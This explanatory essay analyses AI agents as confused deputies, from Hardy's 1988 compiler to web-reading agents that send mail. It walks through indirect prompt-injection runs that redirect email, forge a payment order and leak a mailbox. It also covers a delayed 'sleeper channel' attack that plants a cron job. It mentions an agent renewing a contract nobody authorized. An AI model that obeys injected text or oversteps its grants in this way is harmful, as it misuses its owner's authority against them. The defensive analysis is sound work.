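# Confused-deputy problems in AI agents that can both read the web and send email

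## What is a confused deputy, and why can an AI agent become one?

A confused deputy is a computer program that uses its own authority for someone who lacks it, because the program cannot determine whose purpose it is serving. The term comes from computer security and dates from 1988. Security researchers have recently applied it to AI agents. An agent here is a large language model that an ordinary program runs in a loop, carrying out the actions the model proposes.

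Some AI agents can both read web pages and send email from their owner's account. Anyone can publish a web page, so if a page's text can change what the model proposes next, whoever wrote the page has some influence over the owner's mailbox. The mail server receives any resulting email as an ordinary, properly authenticated message from the owner. Researchers disagree about whether to call this a confused-deputy problem, and the disagreement depends on details of the original case.

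### Hardy's compiler

In *The Confused Deputy*, Norm Hardy (1988) told what he called a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The events had happened about eleven years earlier. Tymshare's operating system protected files much as Unix does. The staff had installed a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a directory named SYSX. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file where it would write optional debugging output.

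The staff wanted to know which language features people used, so they changed the compiler to record statistics in a file called (SYSX)STAT. To let it write there, they gave the compiler a permission called "home files license", which let a program write to files in the directory where it was stored. The same directory held the billing records, (SYSX)BILL.

A user learned the name (SYSX)BILL and gave it to the compiler as the name of the debugging file. The compiler requested that the operating system open that file for output. The operating system checked the compiler's license, found that it covered SYSX, and opened the file. The debugging text then overwrote the billing records.

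The most interesting part of Hardy's paper is its account of why the obvious repairs fail. The compiler could refuse file names outside the user's own directory, but users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse any name in SYSX, but its programmers wrote the code before that directory name existed, and someone with legitimate access to SYSX might want output there. It could refuse (SYSX)BILL in particular, but then someone would have to revise the compiler for each new sensitive file. The code was correct when it was written, but on Hardy's account it became wrong when the staff added the license. To notice this, they would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

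Hardy concluded that the compiler ran with authority from two sources: the user who ran it and the license. It should have used the license to write the statistics and the user's rights to write the debugging output, but it had no way to tell the operating system which authority a given request relied on. Tymshare added a system call to "switch hats", which let a program request a file under its invoker's authority alone. A request for the billing file would then fail, as it should. The patch later proved inadequate because some applications needed more than two authorities, and some kinds of authority had nothing to do with files. The rule for when a program could open a file also kept growing, and the last time Hardy wrote it down, it took fourteen "ands" and "ors".

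### Ambient authority, access-control lists and capabilities

The license is an example of ambient authority, which *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines as authority that a program exercises without selecting it. The paper compares this to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens when someone who qualifies walks up to it. When a Unix program opens a file, it supplies the file's name but no credential, and whether the file opens depends on whose account the program runs under. In the same way, Hardy's compiler named a file, and the operating system accepted the first permission that allowed the request.

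Systems of this kind usually rely on access-control lists. Each list belongs to a resource, such as a file, and records who may do what with it. The main alternative is the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies an object and lets the program holding it access that object. The two can seem to hold the same information in a different order. If a table has a row for each program or user, a column for each resource, and the permitted operations in the cells, an access-control list stores one column and a program's set of capabilities stores one row.

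Miller and his co-authors argue that this picture hides the important part, which is the direction of the reference. An access-control list points from the resource to the user. The program therefore needs a separate way to refer to the resource, usually a name, and a name carries no permission. Anyone can learn the string "(SYSX)BILL" and pass it to a program. A capability points from the program to the resource, so whoever uses one to designate the resource also supplies the permission to use it.

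Hardy's own remedy follows this idea. Instead of using file names, the compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would give it a second capability for the place where the debugging output should go. A user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it, so he could not make the harmful request. The closest common equivalent is the Unix file descriptor, the handle that a program receives when it opens a file, which Miller and colleagues rate as nearly equivalent to a true capability. Hardy was by then senior architect at Key Logic, whose KeyKOS operating system was based on capabilities, so he had a commercial interest in them, but the compiler example is sound regardless. Whether capabilities would protect an AI agent as well is disputed.

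### The agent loop

On each turn of the loop, the program that runs an agent assembles a context: the user's request, any standing instructions from the company that operates the agent, saved notes from earlier work, descriptions of the available tools, and a record of everything done so far. The model takes this context and produces either a message or a tool call. A tool call is a structured request with a tool's name and arguments, such as the address of a page to fetch, or the recipient, subject and body of an email. The program executes the call and adds the result to the context for the next turn.

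Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write one turn as

$$a_t \sim f(\cdot \mid p, \mathrm{Tr}_{t-1}, M_t)$$

Here $a_t$ is the action at step $t$, $f$ is the model, $p$ is the user's prompt, $\mathrm{Tr}_{t-1}$ is the list of earlier actions with their results, and $M_t$ is the agent's memory, which includes the standing instructions. The symbol $\sim$ means that the model draws its action from a probability distribution. That distribution depends on all of these inputs together, even though the notation separates the user's prompt from the results of earlier actions. If the agent's first action fetches a web page, the page's text becomes part of $\mathrm{Tr}$, and every later action depends in part on words that the page's author chose.

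Other software has ways to prevent this. A database programmer, for example, can use a parameterised query, which guarantees that the database engine will never interpret a visitor's text as a command. David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, points out in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that a language model has no equivalent. It predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text so far, and instructions and data reach it in the same stream. Developers can mark a passage as data, or train the model to give some passages priority over others, but in his view this only adds a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that has no such distinction built in. He suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" and thinks that developers may never fully fix the vulnerability.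 He presents this as an engineer's judgement about current models and does not offer a proof.

### Indirect prompt injection

The attack that exploits this single stream was named prompt injection in 2022. In the direct form, the user types the harmful instruction. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places the instruction in content the agent will read, such as a page or an email, and the model follows it as if it came from the user. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV to make the recruiter's software approve them for interview.

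Greshake and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, described an early form of the indirect attack. They observed that applications built on language models had begun to retrieve arbitrary outside content and call other services, and they argued that an attacker could therefore reach an application's users remotely, without access to the application itself. They demonstrated the attack on their own applications and on real systems, including Microsoft's Bing Chat. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) explains the underlying wrong in terms of roles. Whoever writes a web page has the right to decide what it contains, but that right gives them no say over what someone else's agent does.

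However, outside content often contains instructions that an agent should follow. If a user asks for help with a recipe from a website, the instruction "bake at 350°F" is welcome even though a stranger wrote it. Siu and colleagues therefore count an event as indirect prompt injection only if the instruction came from an unauthenticated source and the resulting action does not serve the user's objective. An email that says to forward all customer data to an outside address meets both conditions, whereas following the recipe serves the user's objective.

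It handles the cases in between less well. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to order ingredients for dinner, and the recipe page contains a line telling the agent to pay with the card ending in 9876. They call the result a security violation, even though buying the ingredients serves the task. Yet their combined formula for a secure action allows an unauthenticated instruction whenever the action serves the task, so on that count it would allow the card payment. The same difficulty can arise with email when the owner wants a message sent and the page supplies only the recipient.

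### Who counts as the requester

Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, gives a compact formal definition of the confused deputy. A privilege is a pair of an operation and a resource, written $(o, r)$, such as writing to the billing file. A confused deputy occurs when there are a user $U$, a deputy $D$ and a privilege $(o, r)$ for which four conditions hold:

1. $U$ does not have $(o, r)$.
2. $D$ does have $(o, r)$.
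3. $U$ sends a request to $D$.
4. As a consequence of that request, $D$ exercises $(o, r)$.

Hardy's case fits this definition. The user had no right to write to the billing file, but the compiler did, and it wrote to the file when the user passed it the file's name. The definition applies whenever one party's request causes an action that a different party's authority makes possible. It does not depend on file names, operating systems, or bad intent.

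Recent papers on agents differ on who the requester is in a confused-deputy problem. Siu and colleagues use the term only when the requester is an authenticated user who lacks permission. In their example, an employee asks a company's assistant to show everyone's salary. The employee isn't allowed to open the personnel database, but the assistant has administrative access and fetches the figures. The assistant's mistake is to apply its own permissions instead of the employee's. They classify attacks through a web page separately, as indirect prompt injection.

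Other papers use the term more broadly. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) applies it to any agent with legitimate authority that injected content steers toward an attacker's goal: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." (Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells security software for agents.) *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026), a review of 89 sources, also treats prompt injection as a type of confused deputy problem, in which the agent acts on untrusted content with the human user's authority. In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026), the requester is itself an agent. A compromised agent with few privileges forges a message, and an agent with more privileges accepts it and acts on it.

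*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) also takes the broad view, but identifies the deputy as the program around the model. Suppose that program checks only that the requested tool exists and that the arguments have the right format. An attacker's account number would pass. The program's only evidence that the action is permitted is then the model's own request, which may be repeating text from a hostile page. Tymshare's operating system was in a similar position when a program with a valid license gave it a valid file name.

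The table sets the web-and-mail case beside Hardy's compiler and the salary query.

| | Hardy's compiler | Salary query | Web page and mailbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requester | The user who ran the compiler | An authenticated employee | The page's author |
| Privilege the requester lacks | Writing to the billing file | Reading the personnel database | Sending mail from the owner's account |
| Where the deputy's privilege comes from | The home files license | Administrative access | The owner's grant of mail access |
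| Form of the request | A file name | A typed question | Text on the page |

The last column meets all four of Gallo's conditions if the page's author counts as the requester. This requires some interpretation, because Gallo describes a principal as an authenticated party with a set of privileges, and a request as a message that one component passes to another. The page's author may be anonymous, and the agent fetched the page of its own accord. But Gallo's threat model includes programs that an adversary influences through their inputs, and an anonymous author clearly has no privileges over the mailbox.

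If the owner is treated as the requester, the case no longer counts as a confused deputy. The owner is entitled to send mail from their own account, so the first condition isn't met, and the agent has formally only done something its owner could have done. A permission system that tracks only the owner and the agent will classify the case the same way.

The definition matters most for the remedy it suggests. Under the narrow definition, the remedy is to have the agent act with the user's permissions instead of its own. That would have stopped the salary query, and it resembles the hat that Tymshare gave its compiler. It would not stop the web page attack, because an agent limited to its owner's permissions can still send the owner's mail. The dispute is largely about labels, since nobody in it denies that the attack exists, but a reader who knows only the narrow definition could apply its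 remedy and wrongly consider the problem solved.

*Silent Egress* (2026) also applies the term to agents manipulated by web content, but it distinguishes them from the traditional case. There, it says, the uncertainty is about which party the deputy is serving, whereas with an agent it is about what that party wanted. When a user asks an agent to fetch a web address and the page contains directions to send data elsewhere, the agent cannot reliably tell the user's request from the page's directions. This fairly describes what goes wrong inside the model, but the two uncertainties are hard to separate in practice, because a model that mistakes the page's directions for part of the user's wishes is also serving the page's author.

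### How an agent differs from the compiler

Hardy's compiler was sound until somebody gave it a new permission for an unrelated purpose, and an AI agent can become a confused deputy in much the same way. An agent that only reads the web has no mailbox to misuse until its owner connects one, perhaps months later and for a different task. Surapani and colleagues warn that an agent that someone approved to read a calendar may later gain access to email or payments, and so be able to do more even though no one has deployed new code. They recommend fresh approval whenever an agent gains a tool.

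In other respects the agent is harder to deal with than the compiler, which was deterministic. Given the name of the billing file, the compiler would have overwritten that file every time, and a programmer could have read the code and seen why. An agent's next action is sampled from a probability distribution, so the same page may produce a harmful email in one run and none in the next. The odds depend heavily on wording. In a sandboxed test that Mellafe Zuvic reports, the model glm-4.7 attempted an unauthorized action in 28% of trials when the planted text asked for it crudely, and in every trial when the text presented the same action as a necessary step in the user's task. Randomness also makes it difficult to check the fourth condition of the formal definition, that the agent acted as a consequence of the page, because one has to know which part of the context led to the action. Siu and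 colleagues define an ideal function that would identify that part, but they concede that real systems can only approximate it.

The request also reaches an AI agent differently. Tymshare's user typed a file name where the compiler expected one, so the engineers knew of at least one entry point to guard, even if they could not find a good check to put there. An attacker who writes a web page can put the request anywhere in the text, because any sentence on the page will reach the model. *Silent Egress* compares the attack with server-side request forgery, an older technique in which an attacker makes a server send network requests on the attacker's behalf. That technique requires some knowledge of the server's interfaces and parameter formats, whereas an attacker can describe the desired result to an agent in plain language and the model will produce the call.

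Finally, an agent's authority passes through more layers than in Hardy's case, which involved a user, a compiler and an operating system. Surapani and colleagues distinguish five layers: the human user, the organization that operates the agent, the main agent, any sub-agents it delegates work to, and the tools and services the agents call. In their example, a user asks an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text that calls for a payment. The main agent passes this request to a finance sub-agent but omits the restriction that the task is read-only. The sub-agent then calls the payment service with a valid credential, and the service executes the payment.

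An inbox or website has two roles in such a chain. The agent needs permission to use it, and strangers can use it to put text into the agent's context. Ordinary access control deals with the first role. The payment service at the end of the chain can verify that the credential is genuine, but the request it receives contains no trace of the message that prompted it.

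## How can a job that reads a web page and then sends an email misuse its owner's authority?

Suppose a small company buys packaging from a supplier that posts its prices and delivery times on a public web page. The company's manager sets up an agent to read the page every morning and email a summary to the colleague who places the orders. The job needs two tools, `fetch_page` and `send_mail`, and the model writes the summary between the two calls.

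The agent also has `search_mail`, which returns any messages in the manager's mailbox that match a query. The job never needs this tool, but the manager had to grant it because the connection to her mail account bundles reading with sending. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) states that "a tool connection is not permission to use every capability it exposes". Nothing in this job enforces that principle, because the mail server will run any search that arrives with a valid credential.

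The job can run in at least four ways. It helps to ask, for each call, whose permission allows it and who influenced its arguments.

### Run 1: an ordinary morning

The agent calls `fetch_page` with the address the manager wrote into the job's instructions. Only the manager influenced this call, and it needs no special authority because the page is public. The page's text then enters the model's context.

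The model writes a summary and proposes a `send_mail` call. The colleague's address comes from the manager's instructions, and the body contains the supplier's news that cardboard boxes now cost 4% more. The mail server accepts the message on the manager's authority.

Even when everything goes well, an outsider influences an email sent under the manager's name. She wants this because the job exists to pass on what the supplier wrote, and a rule against all such influence would forbid the job.

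### Run 2: a stranger's message under the owner's name

The agent fetches the same page, but this time the text on it leads the model to change the email. That text may have been written by the supplier, someone who broke into the site, or a customer who posted a review. The model proposes a `send_mail` call to a different recipient, or to the right colleague but with a message chosen by whoever wrote the text, such as an order to pay the next invoice into a new bank account. The manager's authority again makes the call succeed, even though someone else chose the recipient or message she meant to control. The recipient has good reason to trust the email because it comes from her account.

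A log that recorded only tool names would look the same as on an ordinary morning. Even the full text of the email may not show whether the job misused the manager's authority. If the supplier's page lists a new bank account, an email reporting that is an accurate summary, but changing a few words could make the manager appear to order a payment to that account, which would be close to forgery.

The page's author doesn't always need to give the model an instruction. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, distinguish a model that obeys an instruction in outside content from a model whose judgment shifts because of what it reads. They would have an agent satisfy the condition

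$$J(q, d \oplus \delta) = J(q, d)$$

Here $q$ is the user's request, $d$ is the outside material, $J$ is the agent's decision, and $\delta$ is added text that has no bearing on the correct answer. If the supplier adds a claim that it is the most dependable firm in the region, the agent's assessment should stay the same. The condition is hard to check because somebody has to decide which additions are irrelevant. Qu and colleagues also point out that defenses that restrict tool calls do not enforce it, because an agent can make a biased assessment without making any unauthorized call. The distinction between instruction and persuasion may matter more as attacks develop. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible stories.

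A stranger can misuse the owner's authority this way only if the agent can both read content that strangers can write and take an outbound action, meaning one whose effect leaves its environment. Taking away `search_mail` would not prevent the attack, because no step uses it. Lecture slides from UT Austin, which borrow OpenAI's framing, likewise describe every attack as a combination of an untrusted source and a "sink" where a tool can change or disclose something.

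*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) divides the possibilities differently, claiming that any injection that does real harm must either move private data to an unauthorized destination or trigger a capability that the agent was not given. The false payment order seems to do neither, because the agent had permission to email this colleague and the message contains nothing private. If the agent had permission to email only this colleague, an injection that changed the recipient would fit the paper's account, but one that changed only the message would not.

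### Run 3: private mail sent to a stranger

The agent fetches the page, and the text leads the model to propose a `search_mail` call. The page's author has influenced the query, which might target messages about contracts or password resets. The search succeeds because it runs with the manager's authority, and her private messages enter the model's context. The model then proposes a `send_mail` call with those messages in the body and an address from the page as the recipient. The page's author has now used the manager's authority to read her mail and send it, neither of which the author could do alone, and did not need to know what the mailbox contained.

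Private data can also leak through `fetch_page`, which sends a request to whatever web address it receives. If the model adds part of a private message to an address on the attacker's server, the server's log will record that text when `fetch_page` requests the address. Data could therefore still leak after `send_mail` was removed, unless the program also limited which addresses `fetch_page` accepts.

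An agent can also leak secrets to a recipient the user chose. In an example from Qu and colleagues, a user asks an agent to debug an application and email a report to a teammate. Text that an attacker planted in a log file causes the agent to add secret settings to the report. The agent then emails the report to the teammate, who should not have received those settings.

*Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) examines a similar chain in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. Hidden text on a web page leads the agent to read a local file and send its contents out in a web request. Every message is well formed, and every step is a normal tool action. The tools run on two servers, and inspecting either server alone would not reveal the full path, because part of it runs through the model's context.

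The mailbox leak requires an agent that can read untrusted content, read private data, and send something out. If the agent can't read private data, the page's author can still misuse the manager's name but has nothing to steal.

### Run 4: a leak with no attacker

On another morning, nobody has tampered with the page, but the agent has a saved note from an earlier task that the manager may close the office where the colleague works. The page lists longer delivery times to that office. In its summary, the model adds that the delay may not matter because the office could soon close. The agent sends the summary to the colleague in a routine email about cardboard boxes, revealing the possible closure.

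Both calls use the manager's authority, and the email goes to the recipient she chose. The supplier influenced most of the body, but the damaging sentence came from her own notes. Qu and colleagues call this a data flow violation and observe that it can happen even when every tool call matches what the user wanted. In one of their examples, an agent loads credentials while debugging and later includes them in an outgoing email. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) treats the agent as untrusted because even a cooperative agent can carry a sensitive value from one tool to another.

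Accidents of this sort can involve more than private data. In an example from OpenAI's enterprise guide, an agent that processes invoices notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so the work can continue. The vendor and the amount may fall within the agent's limits, but nobody authorized it to enter into a contract.

The accidental leak does not meet Gallo's definition of a confused deputy. The colleague had no right to read the manager's notes but never asked for them, so the agent was not serving a request. The leak otherwise works much like the mailbox leak, because private text enters the context and leaves through a permitted call. A defense that looks only for hostile instructions would miss this leak because it involves none.

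### The lethal trifecta

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison (2025), the blogger who coined the term "prompt injection", warned against combining three capabilities: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry stolen data. In his main example, which closely resembles the morning job, a user asks for a summary of a web page, and text on the page leads the model to retrieve private data and email it to an attacker. Willison does not trust products that claim to filter out attacks, so he advises people who combine tools themselves to avoid having all three capabilities together.

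The morning job has all three capabilities, so it breaks Willison's rule even on days when nothing goes wrong. We can see which harms the rule prevents by imagining that the manager complies by giving up one capability completely. Giving up private data would mean removing `search_mail` and clearing the agent's saved notes.

| What can still happen | Without untrusted content | Without private data | Without outbound actions |
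|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1: the ordinary summary | No | Yes | No |
| Run 2: a stranger's message | No | Yes | No |
| Run 3: private mail sent to a stranger | No | No | No |
| Run 4: an accidental leak | Yes | No | No |

Every choice prevents the mailbox leak, as Willison intended the rule to do. But the only choice that keeps the job running still allows the stranger's message. Willison acknowledged this limit in his series *Prompt injection* in November 2025, writing that the trifecta covers only data theft and that prompt injection can lead to "even nastier risks". The accidental leak can still happen in an agent that reads and sends mail but never reads untrusted content.

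Such an agent is harder to build than it looks from the table. Anyone can send the manager an email, so `search_mail` gives the agent both private data and untrusted content. An agent with full access to a mailbox can have all three parts of the trifecta without opening a web page.

*Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) turns the trifecta into an automatic permission rule. In the paper's example company, an agent that can read the database may not also send external email or make web requests. If the rest of the permission system would grant both, a filter removes the outbound permission. This rule is stricter than Willison's because it bans combining private data with external communication even when the agent reads nothing untrusted. It would therefore stop some accidental leaks to outsiders, but not leaks to colleagues. It would also allow the stranger's message,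 because sending it doesn't require database access.

The same paper calls an agent with the trifecta "unconditionally exploitable", whereas Willison wrote only of "a very good chance" that the attack would work. The odds depend on the model and its safeguards. Willison (2026), in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, reports that none of 720 attempts succeeded against the newest models in a test of coding agents that Anthropic commissioned, although he wanted independent confirmation. The trifecta describes what an attacker could reach but doesn't estimate how often an attack will succeed.

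### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta and widens it. Meta advises that until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session, meaning one conversation or job with its own model context:

- **A:** It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** It can access sensitive systems or private data.
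- **C:** It can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not act autonomously. Its actions need approval from a person or validation by another reliable check. In Meta's main example, a spam message leads a hypothetical assistant called Email-Bot to collect private mail and forward it to an attacker. This is the same as the mailbox leak, except that the attack arrives in an email instead of a web page.

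The morning job has all three properties, so the manager would have to approve each summary before it went out, which would remove much of the benefit of automating it. Meta concedes that some useful agents fit the rule badly, such as background processes where human approval is "disruptive or ineffective".

Meta also allows an agent to keep A and B if it sends new email only to trusted recipients. The manager could do this by restricting `send_mail` to her colleague. If she also restricted `fetch_page`, a page's author could no longer redirect the message or have private mail sent to an outside address. But the false payment order would still reach the colleague, who may be able to act on it. Private mail could also reach the colleague, and sending it only to a trusted inbox does not always prevent it from leaking further. Willison describes a flaw in Microsoft Copilot Cowork, which could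 email its own user without approval. When the user opened such a message, images in it could trigger requests to outside websites, and those requests could carry links to the user's files.

If the manager gives up private data instead, the verdict depends on how she interprets B. Meta's original diagram labeled the combination of A (untrusted input) and C (the ability to change state) "safe". Willison objected that these two can do harm together without any private data, as happens when an agent sends out a stranger's message. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers every sensitive system, including those that hold nothing private. He explained that an agent without B can communicate freely, but only with systems that don't matter to its user's security. Meta then changed the label to "lower risk".

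Under Ayzenberg's reading, permission to send from the manager's account probably counts as B, because people act on mail from her. `send_mail` would then provide both B and C, so an agent that reads one public page and sends one email would have all three properties. The rule would catch the stranger's message, but it would also require supervision for nearly any agent that reads the web and sends mail as its owner. Under the narrower reading, the job could run unattended, and the stranger's message could still go out.

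Neither reading of the rule covers the accidental leak, because an agent with only B and C satisfies it. Meta lists agent mistakes and excessive privileges among the risks the rule does not address. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, written for the security company Sophos, McKerchar argues that people want agents to read their data, understand outside information and act on it, and that this demand pushes useful agents into the dangerous combination. The morning job is a partial exception, since it could work without the mailbox search.

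### Secrecy and integrity in IFTTT recipes

Both rules work by counting powers. An older method, which researchers applied to simple automation services, tracks information instead, so the harms in the four runs can be named separately. The best-known service of this kind is IFTTT ("if this, then that"), whose users connect a trigger in one service to an action in another. Until late 2016, IFTTT called each connection a recipe. For example, one recipe saves every incoming email attachment to a cloud folder.

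In *Some Recipes Can Do More Than Spoil Your Appetite*, Surbatovich, Aljuraidan and colleagues (2017) gave every trigger and action two kinds of label. A secrecy label describes who could know about an event: only the user, people nearby, a restricted online group, or everyone. An integrity label describes who could cause it, ranging from only the user to anyone. An intermediate integrity label covers sources that the user does not control but that others would find hard to manipulate, such as the weather or a major newspaper's website.

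A secrecy violation occurs when information flows from a more private trigger to a less private action, such as posting every new phone photo publicly. An integrity violation occurs when a less trusted trigger controls a more trusted action. For example, setting a phone's wallpaper to the most popular picture in an online forum lets the forum's members choose what appears on the phone's screen. Some events needed several labels because, for example, a cloud folder may be private or shared. The researchers called a violation definite if every combination of labels broke the rules, and possible if only some did.

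The researchers applied the labels to 19,323 unique recipes that users had published by May 2016. To check the labeling, two of them independently relabeled 80 recipes. They agreed fully on 78%, and in the remaining cases one person's labels included all of the other's.

| Violation | Definite or possible | Definite only |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity only | 4,432 (22.9%) | 3,605 (18.7%) |
| Secrecy only | 3,220 (16.7%) | 1,927 (10.0%) |
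| Both | 1,985 (10.3%) | 1,618 (8.4%) |
| Any violation | 9,637 (49.9%) | 7,150 (37.0%) |

In these terms, the stranger's message is an integrity violation, the accidental leak is a secrecy violation, and the mailbox leak is both. Surbatovich and colleagues also marked whether each harm needed a third party. Their example of one that doesn't is a recipe that posts a user's exercise data to Twitter, which could embarrass the user.

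This approach produces many warnings. Even the ordinary morning summary would count as an integrity violation, because a public page influences mail that only the manager should be able to send. When the researchers examined a random sample of the violating recipes for likely harm, they judged a little more than a third innocuous. A later study, *How Risky Are Real Users' IFTTT Applets?*, looked at 732 automations that 28 people had installed. It found that significantly fewer of them posed realistic risks than earlier work had suggested, and the participants were generally unconcerned even after hearing about the possible harms. The figure of about half is therefore best read as the share of published recipes in which a harmful flow was possible, not as a measure of how many users were harmed.

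A recipe also gives an outsider less control than an agent does. The user chooses the recipe's action and fills in details such as the recipient's address, so someone who controls the trigger may influence the text that the recipe sends but cannot pick a new recipient or add a mailbox search. Recipes can combine in unexpected ways. For example, one recipe might add any Facebook photo that tags the user to a phone album, and another might publish everything in that album. But Surbatovich and colleagues could find such chains by matching one recipe's action with another's trigger, because the possible connections were fixed in advance.

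In November 2016 IFTTT replaced recipes with applets, which could also run queries to collect more information before acting. The researchers noted that they might need new labels for this information. `search_mail` also collects more information in the morning job, but an agent's model generates the query after reading the page, whereas an applet's developer sets it in advance.

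## What does running on a schedule add to the danger?

A schedule makes a harmful email harder to catch and more likely to recur. It can also hide where an instruction came from, so that a stranger's words are later mistaken for the owner's. But none of the four runs of the morning job depended on a timer. If the manager typed the same request every day, the same page could lead to the same harmful email.

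### From a manual job to a scheduled one

When the manager runs the job herself, the program can show her a surprising tool call and wait for her answer, but when it runs on a schedule at six in the morning, it has nobody to ask. Vendors deal with this differently. According to Squirro's *Scheduled Tasks and Approvals*, a scheduled run refuses a call that needs approval unless a rule covers it. Anthropic once told users of Claude Code, its coding agent, that scheduled runs had "no approval prompts", but it has since documented runs that can stop and wait for the user.

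According to OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT*, the workspace agents that companies build inside ChatGPT can "keep working even when you're away". By default, they request approval before an action that changes something, such as sending an email. But the person who builds the agent can change this to "Never ask" for some apps, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*. A manager who wants her summary to arrive before she wakes up has an obvious reason to choose that setting, since she would be asleep when the agent asked for approval.

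The job also has to log in without her, so its credentials must be ready before every run. OpenAI offers builders a shared "agent-owned account" for this purpose and advises them to limit what the account can reach. In April 2026, Anthropic included all of a user's connectors (links to outside services such as Slack or Google Drive) in each new scheduled task unless the user removed them. With a default like that, a job that only needs to read one web page and send one email each morning also has access to everything else its owner has connected.

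A schedule also changes what the manager approves. Instead of reading a draft and approving particular words for a particular person, she approves a procedure when she sets up the job in March, and other people will write most of what later passes through it. By October the supplier may have added customer reviews to the page or sold the website. Her approval still applies, although she could not have read any of the new text when she gave it.

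Finally, an attacker gets many attempts. Suppose hostile text stays on the page and each run independently has probability $p$ of following it. The chance of at least one success in $n$ runs is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If $p$ is 1%, an invented figure, the chance of at least one bad email over 250 working days is about 92%, and the manager should expect two or three. In practice, $p$ varies between runs, since someone may clean up the page or the attacker may find better wording. A person who ran the job by hand might notice the first bad email and stop, whereas the scheduled job runs again the next day.

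This calculation holds only if the hostile text stays on the page. If the supplier deletes it, the next run is safe unless the agent saved something from an earlier visit.

### Sleeper channels

Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates*, examine instructions that survive in this way. Untrusted text enters an agent, persists in some kind of storage, and later causes an action without the attacker doing anything in between. They call this a sleeper channel and study it in OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, two open-source programs that run continuously under their owner's identity and combine messaging, memory and scheduling.

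They classify these attacks along two axes. The first is where the influence persists: in the current session's context (M1), in long-term memory (M2), in a skill the agent wrote for itself (M3), in a file (M4), or in a scheduled job or other external trigger (M5). The second is how far the action is separated from the intake. The action may happen on the same surface, such as email or a group chat, in the same session (C0) or a later one (C1). It may also happen on a different channel (C2), reach another person (C3), or run in a different execution context, such as the system's scheduler (C4). C2, C3 and C4 are independent of one another, so the second axis is only partly a scale.

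Ordinary prompt injection belongs at M1 and C0, and earlier research had also covered poisoned memories that take effect in a later session. Maloyan and Namiot concentrate on the opposite corner, M5 and C4, with a case built on OpenClaw's scheduling tool. The tool is named `cron` after the standard Unix scheduler, and only the owner may use it. A stranger who emails the agent to request a scheduled job should therefore get nowhere, so the attack goes through the owner:

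1. The attacker emails a harmless-looking tip about a "daily health-check". The message includes a webhook, a web address to which a program can automatically send its results.
2. The agent's memory system summarizes the email in a note and keeps the address.
3. Days later, the owner asks the agent to set up the health check from that email.
4. The agent retrieves the note and proposes a `cron` job that will send its results to the attacker's address.
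5. OpenClaw treats the request as the owner's and creates the job, which then runs on its own.

The owner can see that the agent is calling the scheduling tool, but nothing connects the address to the person who sent the email. OpenClaw puts markers and a security warning around outside content, but both are only text in the model's context, and no later check uses them. Its approval system covers shell commands but not new scheduled jobs.

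This owner asked for the job described in the email, so a system that checked only whether she wanted it done would correctly find that she did, even though she never chose the destination. The recipe page that names a payment card raises the same problem.

In a position paper, Maloyan and Namiot traced the attack through a fixed version of OpenClaw's source code from April 2026. They report only small probes and leave the measurement of success rates to a later study, whose design they have already published. Given the security warning, the marked note and the owner's request, an unnamed model proposed a valid job with the attacker's address in 19 of 20 trials. A two-stage version succeeded in 7 of 10. In the 20 trials, the note already contained the address, so the result doesn't measure how often a memory system would preserve it. The attack also requires the owner to have turned on scheduling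 and outbound network access, which goes beyond the paper's baseline configuration. Maloyan and Namiot propose a defense that checks the origin of everything that led to an action before the action runs.

### Re-rooting

OpenClaw's ownership check worked as designed, yet the attacker chose where the results would go. Gallo (2026), in *Beyond Proof of Possession*, provides a way to say exactly what went wrong. The paper treats an execution as a chain of steps that begins with a request. Step $i$ carries a set of privileges $C_i$, and the next step may keep or drop privileges but never add any:

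$$C_n \subseteq C_{n-1} \subseteq \cdots \subseteq C_0$$

Later steps in a chain cannot gain a privilege that the original request lacked. If a request carries permission only to read file A, the program handling it cannot write to file B for that request, even if the program has permission to write to it for other reasons.

This prevents a confused deputy only within a single chain. The program might instead start a new chain with its own privileges and act there. In Gallo's reading, Hardy's compiler did this when it overwrote the billing file on its own authority, as if it were doing housekeeping. To exclude such cases, a system must check every effect against the chain it belongs to, and it must also satisfy a condition that the paper calls causal attribution:

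$$\mathrm{CausedBy}(e, r) \Rightarrow \mathrm{Lineage}(e) = \ell_r$$

If a request causes an effect, the system must record that effect in the chain that began with the request. Re-rooting breaks this condition by placing the effect in a new chain with a new origin, and the system then judges the effect by the privileges available in that chain.

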